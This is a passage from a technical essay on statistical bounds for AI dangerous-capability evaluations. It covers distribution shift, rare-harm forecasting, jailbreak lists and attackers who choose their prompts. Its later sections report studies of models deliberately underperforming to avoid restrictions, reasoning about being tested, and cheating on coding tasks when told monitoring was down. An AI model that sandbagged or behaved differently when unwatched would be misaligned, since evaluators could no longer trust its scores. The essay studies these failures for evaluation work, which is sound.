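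The traffic is also selective. The main analysis left out the API (the interface through which programs use the model), ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, employees' use, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. The messages of someone planning an attack could easily be among those left out. OpenAI says that even in the remaining traffic, the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

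Converting the errors into a radius for a capability test can also mislead. The forecast rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. The smallest chi-square divergence that allows this increase is 0.0033, and in the 300-task evaluation that radius would move the 90% bound only from the 271st score to the 278th. The radius is small because calculator hacking is so rare. A radius of 0.0033 allows an event that rare to become 21 times as common, but an event with a probability of 10% can rise only to about 12.4%.

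The multiplier $b$ works better as a cap on the ratio between deployment and test, which gives an ordinary bound with miss rate $0.1/b$. The bound passes the alarm level of 0.80 once $b$ is above about 7.5. With $b=4$, the worst error among the disallowed-content categories, the bound is the 294th score, which is between 0.62 and 0.79, so the reassuring conclusion still holds. With $b=21$, the error for calculator hacking, the bound is the 300th score, 0.95, and the conclusion no longer holds. There is no good reason to think that either factor applies to cyberattack scores.

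A developer could collect the right data by grading a random sample of real sessions after each release on the same scale as the suite. For each release, it would find the lowest percentile of the suite's scores that covered 90% of real sessions. If these were the 93rd, 95th and 98.5th percentiles over three releases, the developer would use the 98.5th for the next one. In the 300-task example, that is the 297th score, 0.79, and the equivalent chi-square radius is about 0.24. The developer could then claim that, with probability at least 75%, this bound covers at least 90% of sessions. No developer seems to have published such data, and the sample would contain few attackers unless the developer had a way to find them.

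Even with the right data, exchangeability would be doubtful. Developers release models in order of increasing capability, so the next model will be more capable than the ones used to set the radius. If the error grew with each release, the largest past error would always be too small, and the true coverage would be zero instead of $m/(m+1)$.

### Updating the bound after release

A developer can avoid assuming exchangeability by adjusting the bound as real sessions come in. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple way to do this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. The bound for session $t$ uses a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, which changes after each graded session:

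$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the score exceeded the bound and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is a step size that the developer chooses. A miss lowers the working rate, which raises the next bound, and each covered session lets the bound fall slightly.

Adding up the changes over $T$ sessions gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

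The working rate can't drift far. Once it reaches zero the bound is vacuous, no score can exceed it, and the rate has to rise again. A similar argument limits it from above, so it always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. The difference between the actual miss rate and the target is therefore at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With a 10% target, a starting rate of 10% and a step size of 0.01, the actual miss rate over 10,000 sessions is within one percentage point of 10%. This holds for any sequence of scores, even one an attacker chose, because the proof uses no probability.

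The guarantee covers only the long-run average, though. In the 300-task example, the bound starts at 0.42. Ten misses in a row would lower the working rate to 0.01 and raise the bound to 0.83, and an eleventh would make it vacuous. All of those sessions could have been complete attacks, and the developer would learn that the original bound was wrong only after they had happened.

The method also requires someone to grade each session soon after it ends, but a cyberattack may not be discovered for months. Updating once per release doesn't help, because with a step size of 0.1 it would take 100 releases to guarantee an average miss rate within ten percentage points of the target.

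Adaptive updating suits decisions a developer can reverse, such as how many sessions to send to human reviewers or how quickly to give more users access. It can't justify releasing a model for the first time if its misuse could cause irreversible harm, or publishing a model's weights, which the developer can't take back.

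## Rare harms, hostile users and models that recognise tests

A robust bound can be correct and still give a developer false assurance. At most about one session in ten will exceed a valid 90% bound, but one session in ten million may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The people most likely to cause one will choose their prompts carefully, and the model may behave differently for them than it did in the test.

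### What a clean result proves about rare harms

A set of 300 scores can't support a coverage level above 300/301, which limits how far raising the level can help with rare harms. A miss rate of one in a million would require 999,999 tasks, even with no distribution shift. Pasche, Lam and Engelke encountered this limit in flood forecasting, where regulators often require very high coverage levels (*Extreme Conformal Prediction*, 2025).

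Pass/fail results have a similar problem. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, $p$ and half of $p$, after an evaluation of $n$ independent prompts that produced no harmful output. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which this clean result changes the odds in favour of the higher rate:

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

For the 520 prompts in AdvBench and harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 44%.

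When the higher rate $p$ is small, halving the odds takes roughly $1.4/p$ clean prompts, so 100,000 are too few if $p$ is below about 1.4 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a billion queries would still produce about 10,000 cases of harm.

Kaur still counts clean results as evidence. If the higher rate is 1%, 520 clean prompts cut the odds almost 14-fold and are stronger evidence than a single harmful output would be. The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay should want the odds cut 100-fold. That takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, but about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

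All these figures assume no distribution shift. With no harmful output in 520 prompts, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57% without shift, but about 3% if we allow for shift within a chi-square radius of 0.05.

### The floor for conformal risk control

A developer could also have the system withhold its riskiest answers. Conformal risk control does this by setting a threshold on a reliability score, so that the average risk of the remaining answers stays below a target $\alpha$. Kotte derives a floor on how much any such method must withhold. Let $\mu$ be the average risk if the system answers everything, $M$ the largest possible risk of one answer, and $a$ the share of answers withheld. The answers given contribute at most $\alpha(1-a)$ to the average and the withheld ones at most $Ma$, so $\mu\le\alpha(1-a)+Ma$. Rearranging gives

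$$a\;\ge\;\frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}.$$

On a standard test of finding names in text, a 72-billion-parameter model had an average risk of 0.24. With a target of 0.10 and $M=1$, the system has to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, however much calibration data it has. For a 3-billion-parameter model with a risk of 0.42, the minimum is 35.6%.

For rare harms the floor is very low. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the target is one in a million, the system must withhold only about 0.01% of its answers. But a low floor is no evidence that a certificate is achievable, because reaching the floor requires a score that picks out almost exactly the harmful answers. If the score carries no information about harm, the only valid rule is to withhold everything.

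Sample size is a more serious obstacle. Kotte compares three statistical bounds. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, would require about 1.5 million harmless answers to certify a harm rate of at most one in 1,000 with 90% confidence. Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of the low variance, would require about 7,000.

The floor also depends on the risk in deployment, which the evaluator doesn't know. A monitor given the true risk of every answer correctly certified none of Kotte's 16 transfers to datasets where the risk was too high. Giving a monitor that information in a dangerous-capability setting would require grading every session.

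### Extrapolating to the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, researchers mostly at Anthropic extrapolate from a small evaluation to a much larger deployment. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. Queries with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.0001% will both usually look safe in a test, but the first is much more likely to cause harm in deployment.

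The researchers convert each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a share of $1/n$ to forecast the worst score among $n$ queries.

Suppose the line gives $\psi=-1.5$ for the worst of 1,000 queries, a probability of about 1%, and $\psi$ rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast probability is then 19% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 55% for the worst of 100,000.

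The main test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Using four Claude models, the researchers took samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

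A tenfold error is tolerable when distinguishing a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but not when distinguishing 5% from 50%. The test conditions were also favorable, because the small and large sets came from the same distribution and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

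Such errors can occur when the evaluation lacks a rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrate this with a game in which the model must keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, and the fitted line described only the weaker attacks. A set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one optimized attack.

A small radius does not protect against this. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the worst cases of two distributions can differ by any amount in a large enough deployment, however small the KL divergence between the distributions. For example, suppose a kind of attack makes up one in a billion cases in the suite's distribution and one in a million real sessions. The KL divergence is only about 0.000006, but ten million real sessions would include about ten such attacks, while ten million cases from the suite's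 distribution would probably include none.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the training needs large sets of scored inputs.

The straight line has a further problem with milestone scores, which can't exceed 1. An evaluator could instead forecast the probability of complete success, but would have to run each task many times to measure it. Pasche and colleagues extrapolate scores directly by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold. For a 99.9% bound, they could take the upper end of a 99.95% confidence interval for the 99.95th percentile. With 300 tasks, one of which scored 0.95, that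 bound would probably be close to 1.

### Making rare outputs common

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by ordinary sampling is expensive. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the researchers use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sample from this version and correct for the change. With $k$ sampled answers $x_i$, the estimate is

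$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500 samples, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100/2,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers sampled directly from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

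The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The brute-force runs also showed that checking a single answer per request can miss a lot of harmful behaviour. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get past refusals. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% at least once in 10,000 samples.

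Rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude. The researchers had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rewording, so testing only the original would have understated the worst risk by a factor of about 200,000.

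The researchers then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups. The method also needs a reliable judge of harm and access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have for the strongest models.

### Attackers choose their prompts

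Because attackers keep whatever works, a fixed suite will tend to understate the scores they can achieve.

Suppose an attacker tries $m$ independent tasks from the suite's distribution and pursues only the one with the highest score. If a share $F(q)$ of single scores is at or below $q$, the best of $m$ is at or below $q$ with probability $F(q)^m$. The distances between the distribution of single scores and the distribution of best scores are

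$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln m-\frac{m-1}{m},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m^2}{2m-1}-1\right).$$

The last column of the table gives the 90% bound for the best score, calculated directly from the ranks of the 300 scores.

| Tasks tried | Total variation | KL | Chi-square | 90% bound on the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.13 | 0.83 |
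| 100 | 0.95 | 3.62 | 24.6 | vacuous |

With 300 scores and a ball large enough to contain this behaviour, the total variation bound becomes vacuous at two tries, the KL bound at three and the chi-square bound at eight. The direct calculation stays informative for more tries because it allows for only one known kind of selection, rather than every shift of the same size, but at ten tries its bound is already above the alarm level of 0.80.

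An attacker who knows which task works best can use only that task. If the suite has 300 tasks, setting $\delta=1/300$ in the formulas for a share $\delta$ of the suite gives a chi-square divergence of 149.5 and a KL divergence of 5.7. A useful 90% bound would then need about 30,000 scores for the chi-square ball and more than $10^{26}$ for the KL ball. Both divergences are infinite if attackers use tasks that the suite could never have contained.

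### Bounding a defined set of attacks

For hostile users, listing the attacks and bounding the worst result usually makes more sense. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and one always works while the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, and a chi-square radius of 0.05 raises it only to the 4.1% calculated earlier. But an attacker who finds the working jailbreak succeeds every time, and the chi-square ball would need a radius of 49.5 to include them.

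The evaluator can combine such a list with conformal prediction. For each of the 300 tasks, the evaluator runs the model once with every attack on the list and keeps the highest score. The 271st smallest of these 300 maximum scores is a 90% bound on the best result anyone could get on a new task by trying each listed attack once. It holds even if the attacker knows in advance which attack works best. With 20 attacks, this takes 6,000 runs.

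The bound still assumes that the new task comes from the suite's distribution. If attackers also choose the task, the evaluator has to look at the highest score over all tasks and attacks, which in the example is at least 0.95. The bound also does not cover attacks missing from the list. As the rewordings showed, a small change to a listed attack can produce a very different result.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) show how much an evaluator can prove about a defined distribution of attacks. Their program explores a model's possible responses in order of probability and checks each finished response against a fixed rule. Adding up the probabilities gives guaranteed upper and lower limits on the chance of an acceptable response to a prompt, with no sampling error. They applied it to five open-weight models in tests of privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text.

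They then sampled adversarial system prompts from a distribution they had specified. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of that distribution was risky for every model and task, where "risky" means that the chance of an acceptable response was below a set threshold. This is strong evidence that those attacks are dangerous, but a low figure would have been weaker evidence of safety, because real attackers may draw their prompts from a different distribution.

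Skilled red-teamers can go beyond a fixed list of prompts by adapting their attacks. Kaur shows that one campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if it separates dangerous models from safe ones well. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds of danger ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to cut the odds as much, if dangerous models have a harm rate of 0.001 and safe ones 0.0005. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, five failures together cut the odds less than ninefold.

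To estimate the first success rate, the evaluator has to run the campaign on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the rate.

### When the model behaves differently in a test

Reweighting prompts can't correct for a model that recognises a test. Even if the suite contained every real prompt in the right proportions, leaving nothing to reweight, the bound could be wrong if the model recognised the simulated network around the prompt and changed its behaviour. Ai and Ren's ball around the outcomes could include this change, but an evaluator can't set the ball's radius from test scores alone, because the model produced all of those scores in a test.

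The score will be too low if the model deliberately underperforms or refuses a task because it looks like a safety test, and too high if, as Li and colleagues warn, the model exploits its knowledge of the test to cheat. A model that believes it is in a simulation may also attempt attacks that it would refuse to make on real systems. That belief can be mistaken. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models accidentally given internet access during cybersecurity tests had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real.

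Deliberate underperformance is the greater concern for a developer who relies on a low score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined how this kind of reasoning develops. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming by OpenAI's o3 increased on both capability and alignment evaluations during a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities, before any safety training.

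In one test, they told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in a second version, that scoring below it would. Over the training stage, reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly in the first version but not in the second. This suggests that the increase had more to do with the incentive than with a general tendency to mention tests.

In the first version, the rate of deliberate underperformance was 1.7% at the end of that training stage and 10.8% in the released model. If a model held back on 10.8% of the 300 cyberattack tasks and could get any score on them in real use, the total variation between test and deployment scores could be as high as 0.108, which is above the 0.097 at which the 90% bound becomes vacuous. But the 10.8% rate comes from a test that gave the model an explicit reason to underperform, and there is no good basis for assuming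 the same rate in an ordinary capability test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya separately measured recognition of alignment tests, which stayed at zero on the capability evaluations.

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal such behaviour, but finding no sign of it is harder to interpret. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, while falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight.

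More tasks may not help either. Kaur notes that a model could adopt a single strategy for the whole test once it infers that it is being tested. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would hide its capability throughout. A dangerous model then has at least a 20% chance of producing a clean result, so a clean result can cut the odds of danger at most fivefold, whether the suite has 300 tasks or 300,000.

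### Testing whether a model is holding back

Realistic tests, such as replayed conversations, make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) propose a method that can work even when the model knows. They fine-tune the model on synthetic documents that make a particular cue believable, such as a notice that monitoring is down, and then compare its behaviour with and without the cue.

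The researchers first examined 13 open-weight models, none of which reliably concealed misbehaviour when it suspected oversight. They therefore gave two models hidden goals through prompts, and used a third that Redwood Research had trained to seek reward. In one experiment, DeepSeek V3.1 attempted coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Before the fine-tuning, it cheated in 16% of attempts when a notice said that monitoring was down, and it often reasoned that the notice was a trap. After the fine-tuning, it cheated in 58%. It never cheated when told that monitoring was active.

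Across the experiments, the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour widened by 24 to 68 percentage points. One of the tests concerned deliberate underperformance, so the method could also be useful for capability scores. However, the fine-tuning often damaged the models' reasoning, and the researchers had to add a training step to limit the damage. In a capability test, such damage could hide the improvement the evaluator is looking for.

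An evaluator could use the method to estimate how often a model deliberately holds back. Suppose the evaluator picks 60 of the 300 tasks at random, and none of them scores higher after the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning stops all holding back and does not damage the model, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the original model held back on less than about 4.9% of tasks. Allowing that share of tasks to have any score raises the 90% bound from 0.42 to 0.57.

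Haroen and colleagues caution that an unchanged result doesn't rule out the hidden tendency. If the model still detects signs of a test after fine-tuning, it could hold back on all 60 tasks both times, and the evaluator would see no difference.

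## Reporting a result when the radius cannot be justified

An evaluator can't tell from test scores alone how far deployment will differ from the test. In the 300-task example, about 1% of real sessions will score above 0.80 if deployment resembles the suite. If instead a fifth of the sessions are attacks of a kind missing from the suite, and the model completes all of them, about 21% will score above 0.80. The 300 test scores are the same in both cases, so any estimate based on them alone will be wrong by about ten percentage points or more in at least one case.

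*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this kind of argument to reach a general result about models that behave differently on inputs that are rare in testing but common in use. No estimate based on such a model's outputs can be reliable until the tests contain enough of those inputs. One example is a self-driving car that encounters very little snow in testing but is then driven only in a snowy region.

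Logs of real prompts show only how the prompts have changed. Ai and Ren point out that the change in outcomes for a given prompt is not identifiable, meaning the available data can't determine it.

A ball around the suite's distribution still needs a radius, and that choice can determine whether the bound exceeds the alarm level of 0.80. With a chi-square radius of 0.2, the 90% bound is the 296th score, which is below the alarm level. With a radius of 0.4, it is the 298th score, 0.83, which is above it. The 300 scores give no reason to prefer either radius.

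### Is the radius just the conclusion restated?

A critic could say that the calculation is circular. Suppose the developer wants to claim that the next session will score 0.80 or less with probability at least 90%. With the threshold fixed at 0.80, the radius only limits how much the share of sessions scoring above it can grow. A chi-square radius of 0.287 lets that share grow from about 1.3% to 10%. If the developer assumes a smaller radius, it has already assumed that fewer than 10% of sessions will score above 0.80, which is what it wanted to show.

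When all the scores are distinct, choosing a threshold directly gives the same prediction sets as finding the largest radius compatible with that threshold and using the ball of that radius. Cauchois and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 3.1, though for a different purpose. A developer can therefore start from the bound it would like to publish and work back to a radius that produces it. Assuming that real use falls within that radius is stronger than assuming the bound itself, because the ball also rules out large shifts that only rearrange the low scores.

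This objection is convincing when the radius has no source, but less so when the radius comes from a measurement on other suites, releases or thresholds, because the measurement adds outside information. For example, suppose an earlier model was too weak to score above 0.80 on anything. After its release, the developer graded a sample of real sessions and found that 20% exceeded that model's 90% bound, which implies a chi-square divergence of at least 0.056. If the new model's shift is no larger than 0.056, at most about 5% of its sessions will score above 0.80. Graded sessions from the new model could prove this prediction wrong.

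The value 0.056 is only the smallest shift that could explain the earlier loss of coverage. The full shift could have been much larger, especially among the highest scores, and the next one could be larger still. Using an outside measurement avoids circular reasoning, but the developer still has to argue that the new shift will be no larger than the measured minimum.

### The break-even radius

If the developer can't justify a radius, the evaluator can instead report how large a shift would overturn the conclusion. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) takes this approach to prediction systems. It defines a system's stability as the smallest shift, measured by KL divergence, that raises its average loss above a tolerable level. The paper argues that engineers can more easily decide how much loss is tolerable than how large a divergence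 to expect.

For the claim about 0.80, the calculation needs only one number from the suite. Of the 300 scores, 297 are at or below 0.80, which becomes a share of $\beta=297/301$, or 98.7%, after the correction for sample size. The claim can fail once deployment is far enough away for that share to drop below 90%. The break-even radii are

$$\mathrm{TV}=\beta-0.9=0.087,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{\beta}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{1-\beta}=0.119,$$

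$$\chi^2=\frac{(\beta-0.9)^2}{2\beta(1-\beta)}=0.287.$$

All three describe the same event, a rise in the share of scores above 0.80 from about 1.3% to 10%, or 7.5-fold. Stricter claims about the same threshold leave much less room:

| Claimed probability of a score of 0.80 or less | Total variation | KL | Chi-square | Rise in the share above 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.087 | 0.119 | 0.287 | 7.5-fold |
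| 95% | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.051 | 3.8-fold |
| 98% | 0.007 | 0.0015 | 0.0017 | 1.5-fold |

The break-even radius is also sensitive to single tasks. If a second grader moved one of the three alarming scores below 0.80, the chi-square figure for the 90% claim would rise from 0.29 to 0.41. If the grader instead moved a fourth score above 0.80, it would fall to 0.21. To account for sampling error, an evaluator should also report the radius calculated from the 95% upper limit on the share of scores above 0.80. That limit is about 2.6%, which lowers the break-even radius to 0.11. Namkoong and colleagues similarly prove that, for average loss, stability can be harder to estimate the further the tolerable level lies above the current average.

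The useful information is the distance from 1.3% to 10%, because readers can compare it with shifts that researchers have measured. Saying "the claim fails if more than 10% of sessions score above 0.80" only restates the claim.

### Comparing the break-even radius with measured gaps

Several experiments described earlier give a share of cases beyond some line before and after a shift. For the image datasets and the exam questions, these are the cases outside a conformal bound. For calculator hacking, they are the forecast and actual rates of the misbehaviour. Each pair of shares implies a minimum distance between the two distributions:

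| Shift | Share beyond the line | Total variation | KL | Chi-square | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even for the 90% claim | 1.3% to 10% | 0.087 | 0.119 | 0.287 | 7.5-fold |
| Remade CIFAR-10 images | 5% to 12% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2.4-fold |
| Remade ImageNet images | 10% to 20% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 2-fold |
| New temperature or quantization, MMLU-Pro questions | 10% to 36% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 3.6-fold |
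| Calculator hacking, forecast and real use | 0.0017% to 0.035% | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 21-fold |

Whether a shift exceeds the break-even point depends on the measure used. The ImageNet remake exceeds it in total variation but is far below it in KL and chi-square. The change of settings exceeds it in all three, but the share of cases beyond the line rose by less than the break-even factor of 7.5. Calculator hacking exceeds the break-even point only on this fourth measure. A developer who reported only one figure could make the result look safe against almost any of these shifts, so a report should give all four.

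The measured distances are minimums, so a value above the break-even radius is a clear warning, but a value below it is little reassurance. For the 95% claim, even the distances for the two image remakes exceed the break-even radius in total variation, KL and, narrowly, chi-square. None of these experiments measured dangerous capabilities.

### How other fields decide what is plausible

Epidemiologists faced a similar problem in the debate over smoking. Lung cancer was far more common among smokers, but a hidden factor such as a hormone might have made people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues asked how strong such a factor would have to be. They concluded that the factor would have to be so closely linked to smoking that it could not reasonably exist (recounted in Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021, *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*).

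This approach became known as sensitivity analysis. Paul Rosenbaum's version compares people who have the same measured characteristics $x$ but different hidden ones, $u$ and $u'$. The odds that they receive a treatment may differ by up to a factor $\Gamma$:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{\text{odds}(x,u)}{\text{odds}(x,u')}\le\Gamma.$$

At $\Gamma=1$, hidden differences have no effect on who gets the treatment. The researcher raises $\Gamma$ until the conclusion fails and reports that value.

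Jin, Ren and Candès combine a closely related model with conformal prediction. For each person, they compute a 90% prediction interval for the effect of a treatment and find the smallest $\Gamma$ at which the interval includes zero. In data on a programme meant to change students' mindsets, they found a positive effect for about 20% of treated students at $\Gamma=1$. That share fell to about 7% at $\Gamma=2$ and 3.5% at $\Gamma=3$.

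They also prove that searching through every value of $\Gamma$ doesn't increase the error rate. The same reasoning applies to the break-even radius, because the bound never falls as the radius grows. If the true shift is within the break-even radius, its bound is at most 0.80. Any session scoring above 0.80 then also exceeds that bound, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. The evaluator can therefore try every radius and report the break-even value without raising the error rate.

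The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, condenses the analysis into one number. For an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1, *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the formula

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

If a treatment appears to double a risk, $E$ is about 3.4, which means a hidden factor would need risk ratios of at least 3.4 with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the whole effect.

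None of these numbers shows whether such a factor is likely. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes computing the probability that a strong enough factor exists. For an AI evaluation, that would require a probability distribution over the size of the shift. Without graded sessions from deployment, the distribution would mostly reflect the evaluator's opinion, but writing it down would at least let others challenge it.

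Researchers have found several more practical benchmarks for the hidden factor, one of which is the strength of factors they have already measured. *Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (2026) uses the measured risk factors in a long-running heart study this way, but acknowledges that a stronger hidden factor could still exist. An evaluator could similarly compare test runs with and without extra tools. If a debugger alone raises the share of scores above 0.80 fivefold, a break-even point of 7.5-fold leaves little margin.

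Researchers can also name a suspected factor and assume limits on its strength. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) gives an example in which smoking was the suspected hidden cause of a link between formula feeding and infant deaths from respiratory disease. The assumed risk ratios were at most 4 between smoking and death and at most 2 between smoking and feeding method. By the standard formula, smoking could inflate the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most 4 × 2/(4 + 2 − 1), or 1.6, which was too little to explain the result.

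Fixed cutoffs are less helpful. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure instability as $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the smallest divergence from the test distribution that overturns a finding. Values near 1 mean that a tiny shift is enough to overturn it. They suggest treating values above 0.6 as unstable, but say that any cutoff should generally depend on the expected shift. The 90% claim about 0.80 has an s-value of $e^{-0.119}$, or 0.89, so it counts as unstable. To lower it to 0.6, the evaluator would need about 4,260 tasks with no score above 0.80, so no 300-task suite could meet the cutoff.

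The s-value for a single variable is more informative. It lets the distribution of that variable change but holds fixed the distribution of everything else given that variable. Suppose all three scores above 0.80 came from the 100 shortest tasks. Even if every deployment task were that short, only about 3% of scores would be above 0.80, so no change in task length alone could overturn the 90% claim. An evaluator could then concentrate on changes in tools and user skill.

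### A worked case from medicine

*Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) shows how to turn a break-even value into something experts can judge. The paper tests two models for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 10,000 emergency patients from one hospital to see whether the models would still be accurate enough if doctors elsewhere ordered a particular blood test more often.

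They measured the shift with a number $a$ between 0 and 1, where a larger $a$ lets the worst case concentrate on a smaller share of the data. The ordinary model fell below the safety threshold when $a$ exceeded 0.65. To judge whether such a shift was plausible, they converted $a$ into the largest share of patients who could receive the test. The original share was 11%, and experts thought it could reach at most 50%, which corresponds to $a=0.79$. The ordinary model could therefore become unsafe within the plausible range, while a model trained to tolerate changes in test ordering stayed above the threshold throughout.

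Data from a second hospital supported the method. Doctors there ordered the test for 23% of patients, which corresponds to $a=0.53$, and the ordinary model's accuracy was close to the predicted worst case. But when Subbaswamy and colleagues also let patients' demographics and disease rates shift, both models became unsafe after only a small change, so the choice of ball reversed the verdict on the more robust model.

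AI evaluators rarely have a conversion as clear as a test-ordering rate. The nearest equivalent may be the share of sessions in which a skilled user guides the model through an attack. If 40% of these sessions scored above 0.80 and the rest scored like the suite, the 90% claim would fail once skilled-user sessions made up about 22% of the total. Security staff could probably say whether 22% was plausible for a given group of customers, but they would have no intuition for a chi-square radius of 0.287.

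### A model statement and how to judge one

A developer with no defensible radius could report the 300-task result like this:

> The model made one attempt at each of 300 independent cyberattack tasks, with the model version, tools, token limit and temperature listed in the appendix. The score is the share of milestones reached. Three scores were above 0.80, and the highest was 0.95. For one attempt at a new task from the same source, the score will be 0.42 or less with probability at least 90%. The developer has not measured how far real sessions differ from these tasks and claims no radius. The statement "the next session will score 0.80 or less with probability at least 90%" can fail if the share of scores above 0.80 rises from about 1.3% to 10%. This is a total variation of 0.087, a KL divergence of 0.119 or a chi-square divergence of 0.287. Once sampling error in the suite is allowed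 for, a rise from 2.6% to 10% would be enough, which is a chi-square divergence of 0.11. The suite contains no attacks on industrial equipment or medical devices and no sessions with expert help. The result does not bound the best score that a determined attacker could get, and it is not evidence that the model lacks the capability.

A reader can check a statement of this kind with six questions:

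1. Which population is the claim about? "Users" is too vague, because a claim about all customers says almost nothing about attackers.
2. What is the score, and what counts as one case? The bound for one attempt doesn't apply to the best of five.
3. Which ball did the evaluator use, and with what formula? The two common definitions of chi-square differ by a factor of two.
4. Where did the radius come from? A figure from subgroups, prompts or past releases needs an argument that the next shift will be no larger. Without a source, the radius is only an assumption, and the evaluator may have chosen it after seeing the scores.
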